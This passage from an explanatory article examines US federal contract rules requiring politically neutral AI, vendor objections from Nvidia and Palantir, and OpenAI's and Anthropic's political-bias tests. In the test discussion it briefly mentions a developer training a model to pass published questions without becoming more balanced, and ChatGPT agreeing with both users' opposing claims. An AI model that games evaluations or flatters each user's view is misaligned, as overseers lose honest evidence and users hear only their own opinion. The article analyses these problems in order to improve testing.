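None of these has to include a test for political bias. If the planned use calls for more, as a public chatbot might, an agency can also request the system prompt, a description of the content filters, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It can also ask about training outside the United States and changes made to satisfy another government's rules. The answers could help reveal a slant towards a foreign state.

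An agency can also ask companies that build on somebody else's model to disclose any system prompts, filters or fine-tuning they added. This is sensible, since in the experiment with 12 personas, a persona in the system prompt changed models' quiz answers much more than the choice of model did. Vought tells agencies to allow for resellers and integrators knowing less about a model than its developer does.

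Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms seem fair. Under the memo, agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them, so a long contract could run for years without the new terms.

The memo also tells agencies to label the requirements as material to payment. This makes it easier to end a contract when a vendor refuses to correct a violation. It also increases the vendor's risk under the False Claims Act, because a company that knowingly makes a false statement about a material requirement can owe three times the government's loss. A contractor would therefore be wiser to promise to run a particular test and report the results than to promise that its product is neutral.

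### Nvidia and Palantir object from opposite sides

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many agencies use, then had to turn the principles into contract language. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), was in some ways stricter than the order. It named DEI as a dogma and banned developers from encoding ideological judgements, without the order's exception for judgements the user had asked for. It also made the contractor responsible for the model provider's compliance, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or the provider's discretionary policies.

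The law firm Baker Botts pointed out that the draft had no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tests its product for bias against demographic groups, as state laws increasingly require, the government might regard the testing itself as ideological.

GSA published a revised draft in June. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the draft's duties applied throughout the supply chain, including to developers that might have no part in the government contract. More than 75 comments followed, and Will (2026) describes the main ones in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

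Nvidia objected on behalf of developers that publish open-weight models. Such a developer may have no relationship with the government and may never receive its data, so it can't meet the contract's obligations. Nvidia argued that the rule would therefore exclude open models from government work. PSC (2026), a contractors' trade association, also called these obligations unworkable.

Palantir, whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control, calling this "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption", and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Microsoft also raised concerns about third-party and open models. Another association, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, wrote that contractors in these roles cannot "as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

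If GSA had accepted both Nvidia's and Palantir's arguments in full, nobody would have been responsible for an open model's behaviour on Palantir's platform. Palantir is right that it can't control how another company trains a model, but it chooses which models to offer, and it can test them, write the system prompt and drop a model that fails. It is reasonable to hold a builder responsible for those parts of a product.

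### Who answers for another company's model

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026 as a "class deviation", which lets it depart from its own regulations before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. It covers purchases, including document and office tools, in which a language model is a significant feature and handles government data. It does not cover a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

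Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the ban on partisan judgements is gone. The contractor must instead use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that the model answers factual questions accurately and objectively and acknowledges uncertainty. A company that builds on another's model usually can't design or train it, so its efforts will mostly go into choosing and configuring one.

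The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must pass it on to some subcontractors. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), these are companies that design, develop, deploy or operate the model and also handle government data. That definition suggests different results for the two usual ways of building on another company's model.

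| | Model used through its provider's API | Open-weight model on the contractor's own servers |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers to the government? | The contractor | The contractor |
| Does the clause also bind the model's developer? | Probably, because its service handles government data | Probably not, because it never receives the data |
| Who can retrain the model? | Mainly the provider | The contractor |
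| What if the developer withdraws the model? | The contractor has to pass on the notice and arrange access to a successor | The contractor can keep using its copy |

This largely follows Nvidia's proposal that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Palantir got less of what it wanted. A contractor now has to make only "best efforts" when vetting subcontractors, but it can't transfer its responsibility to them. The clause also overrides conflicting commercial terms, so a contractor can't answer a government complaint by pointing to a provider's terms of service.

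On request, the contractor must supply documentation and explain how it tests for violations of the unbiased AI principles, which remain in this part of the clause. It must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. If it identifies a change that materially increases biased output or makes answers less truthful, it must notify the government within seven days.

Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. A contractor that never tests its product might therefore never have anything to report. The government's right to run its own automated tests partly makes up for this. Those tests apply to the system as its users receive it, with the contractor's prompts and settings. That is the right thing to test, given how differently Grok behaved with and without xAI's instructions for the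 chatbot on X.

Before replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the government try the new one alongside the old for 30 days if it is a major version and 15 if it is a minor one. When another company controls the retirement date, the contractor has five business days to pass on that company's notice. Zava gives the example of Anthropic's announcement on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. A contractor covered by the clause would have had to tell the agency by 7 October, leaving 54 days to test a replacement.

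The government may suspend use of a model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. If the government terminates an order for cause, it can charge the contractor up to 25% of the order's value for decommissioning. For example, if a contractor sold an agency a $2 million chatbot that runs on another company's model, and removing it cost $700,000, the contractor would owe at most $500,000. It would also lose the remaining income from the order, even if the cause was an update by the model's provider.

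### What is left of the neutrality rule

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). She said the earlier requirement was technically and contractually unworkable.

The government can still test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final version reduces but doesn't eliminate officials' opportunity to put political pressure on a vendor.

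The Pentagon's guidance, dated 20 October 2026, is closer to the original order. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the guidance includes three templates: one for choosing which documents to demand, one for telling bidders about them, and one for writing the principles into contracts. Each part of the department must comply with the White House directives but can adapt the wording. A builder that sells the same chatbot to a civilian agency and to the Army could therefore have to meet two different descriptions of neutrality.

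The civilian agency might also ask for more than GSA does. The executive order and the budget office's memo still apply to agencies that buy through GSA, so those agencies may add neutrality terms to the orders they place.

### Is the order's own definition partisan?

Critics argue that the order claims to require neutrality, but the only ideology it condemns by name is one that its author opposes. The order lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as concepts that DEI brings into AI. It has no corresponding list from the right. Trump's account of the policy was hardly neutral either. At the signing, he said, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

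The administration argues that developers had built social agendas into models, making them less accurate. The order mentions a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, and another that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other groups. It also cites a model's answer that nobody should "misgender" a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The administration adds that it is only declining to buy models that put ideology ahead of truth, not regulating what companies sell to the public.

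The examples are real grounds for complaint. Even someone who doesn't care about DEI could object to a model that praises one race's achievements and refuses to praise another's. But two of the three examples are about images, while the order covers models that respond in natural language. The examples are also weak evidence about ordinary written answers, which are mostly what agencies buy models for.

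The list of concepts is harder to defend. For example, research can partly answer whether unconscious bias affects hiring. A model that accurately summarised the studies would satisfy the truth-seeking principle, but an official could accuse it of including a forbidden concept. A rule that banned models from denying such bias, whatever the evidence, would be just as partisan.

The general wording, by contrast, prohibits a hidden instruction to favour Republicans as clearly as one to favour Democrats. The budget office kept that wording and dropped the example, which makes its version fairer. Whether agencies apply it fairly will depend on the tests they use. An agency that looks only for left-leaning content could reject a model that leans left and miss one that leans just as strongly to the right or towards a foreign government.

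### OpenAI's 500 questions

Vendors had already begun to publish their own tests. OpenAI's October 2025 test has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from a strongly worded liberal question, through a neutral one, to a strongly worded conservative one. An invented set on rents might include "Why do politicians let greedy landlords throw families out?", "What are the effects of rent caps?" and "Why do socialists want to wreck the housing market?"

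Another OpenAI model grades each reply from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five forms of bias.

| Form of bias | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view instead of answering it |
| User escalation | Repeating and strengthening the user's political language |
| Personal political expression | Presenting a political opinion as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out or playing down a legitimate side |
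| Political refusal | Declining a political question without good reason |

OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and showed moderate bias on strongly worded ones. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more bias than conservative ones did. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, including o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107).

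Averages like these are hard to interpret. A score of 0.10 could mean that every reply is slightly biased or that one in ten is extremely biased. Combining different forms of bias in one score can also hide a serious fault in one of them. If the overall score were a plain average of the five, a model that scored 0.5 for one-sided coverage and 0 for everything else would get 0.10.

OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use show any political bias has a similar problem, because it is a share of replies on all subjects. If one reply in 1,000 is about a contested political question (the true figure may be quite different), 0.01% of all replies would be 10% of the political ones. An agency buying a chatbot to explain immigration policy would need to know the rate of bias among political replies.

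OpenAI based the test on its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. At the time, the spec's default was an objective point of view, with a fair account of the significant positions on contested questions. Models could still state well-established facts plainly and did not have to treat every question as open. The test therefore measures how well the models meet OpenAI's idea of objectivity, which a customer may not share.

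### Anthropic's pairs of requests

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, gives a model pairs of opposite requests and compares the replies. Its 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as essays, stories and analysis. Vought suggested this kind of evidence a month later, when he gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation.

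In an invented pair, one user asks for an essay arguing that the minimum wage should rise, and another asks for an essay arguing that it should not. Suppose a model gives the first user four paragraphs with evidence on poverty and staff turnover. It gives the second user one paragraph, which begins with a warning that many economists disagree. A grader model looks at three things:

- **Even-handedness.** The model fails, because the second essay has less depth and weaker evidence.
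- **Opposing perspectives.** Only the second essay acknowledges the other side.
- **Refusals.** There are none, since the model wrote both essays.

If the model had written each user four strong paragraphs with no caveats, it would have passed on even-handedness, even though neither essay acknowledged an opposing view.

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader and scored rivals as well as its own models.

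| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

With 1,350 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 95% is at least 1.2 points, so a one-point difference between neighbours in the table means little. Chance can't explain GPT-5's lower score or Llama's much lower one in the same way. Two competitors scored higher than Claude with Anthropic's own grader, which counts in Anthropic's favour. But the grader is a Claude model, so it could still judge political answers by the same standards Claude uses to write them.

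The scores for opposing perspectives were far lower. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its replies, Grok 4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 28%. Omitting the other side may be what a user wants in a persuasive essay, but it would be a serious weakness in a government information service.

Anthropic wants Claude to do more than treat opposite requests equally. The constitution it published in January 2026 describes the character it wants Claude to have. Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. It should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear. Builders can switch off the default balance for some purposes, such as debate practice, so an agency can't infer from the constitution how a contractor's Claude product will behave. The agency needs to see what the contractor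 changed.

### Passing one test and failing another

The same model can do well on Anthropic's test and badly on the Washington Post's because Anthropic's requests mostly specify which side to take or which way to lean, while the Post's questions left that choice to the model. A model that writes equally good essays for and against a higher minimum wage may still give only the arguments in favor when asked whether the minimum wage should rise.

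A model that agrees with every user can also pass a test that compares its replies to opposing claims. When ChatGPT agreed with both of Forum AI's opposing claims about voter ID laws, its replies could have looked perfectly even-handed as a pair, although each user would have heard only their own opinion. OpenAI's test is better suited to catching this because it counts escalating the user's view as bias.

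Even tests that both use pairs can disagree. In the study by Phan and colleagues, the best commercial models scored about 90% on Anthropic's requests but less than 50% on the researchers' own pairs. Anthropic's grader mainly compares how much help each side gets. The researchers' grader checks for differences in tone and framing, so two essays of equal length and quality can pass the first test and fail the second if one of them has a contemptuous tone.

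Test results can depend as much on the set-up as on the questions. Anthropic tested Claude with its chat app's system prompt in place, and Phan's team found that similar instructions made Claude more even-handed. A contractor that uses the API doesn't get that prompt, so it can't use Anthropic's scores as evidence about its own product unless it adds similar instructions and repeats the test.

An agency can do this for Anthropic's test because the company has published its requests and its instructions to the grader. OpenAI has published examples and described its grading, but not the full set of questions, so outsiders can build a similar test but can't check OpenAI's scores. The drawback of publishing questions is that a developer can train a model to pass them without making it more balanced elsewhere.

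Secret questions avoid that problem, but they make it harder for a contractor to check a failing result. In the March draft, GSA reserved the right to keep its benchmarks and methods secret. If it had done so, a contractor that failed would have had no way to find out whether its model or the test was slanted. An agency could instead publish its method, its scoring rules and a sample of its questions, and keep the other questions private. If people from both parties had approved the questions in advance, a contractor would also have less reason to think the test favoured one side.
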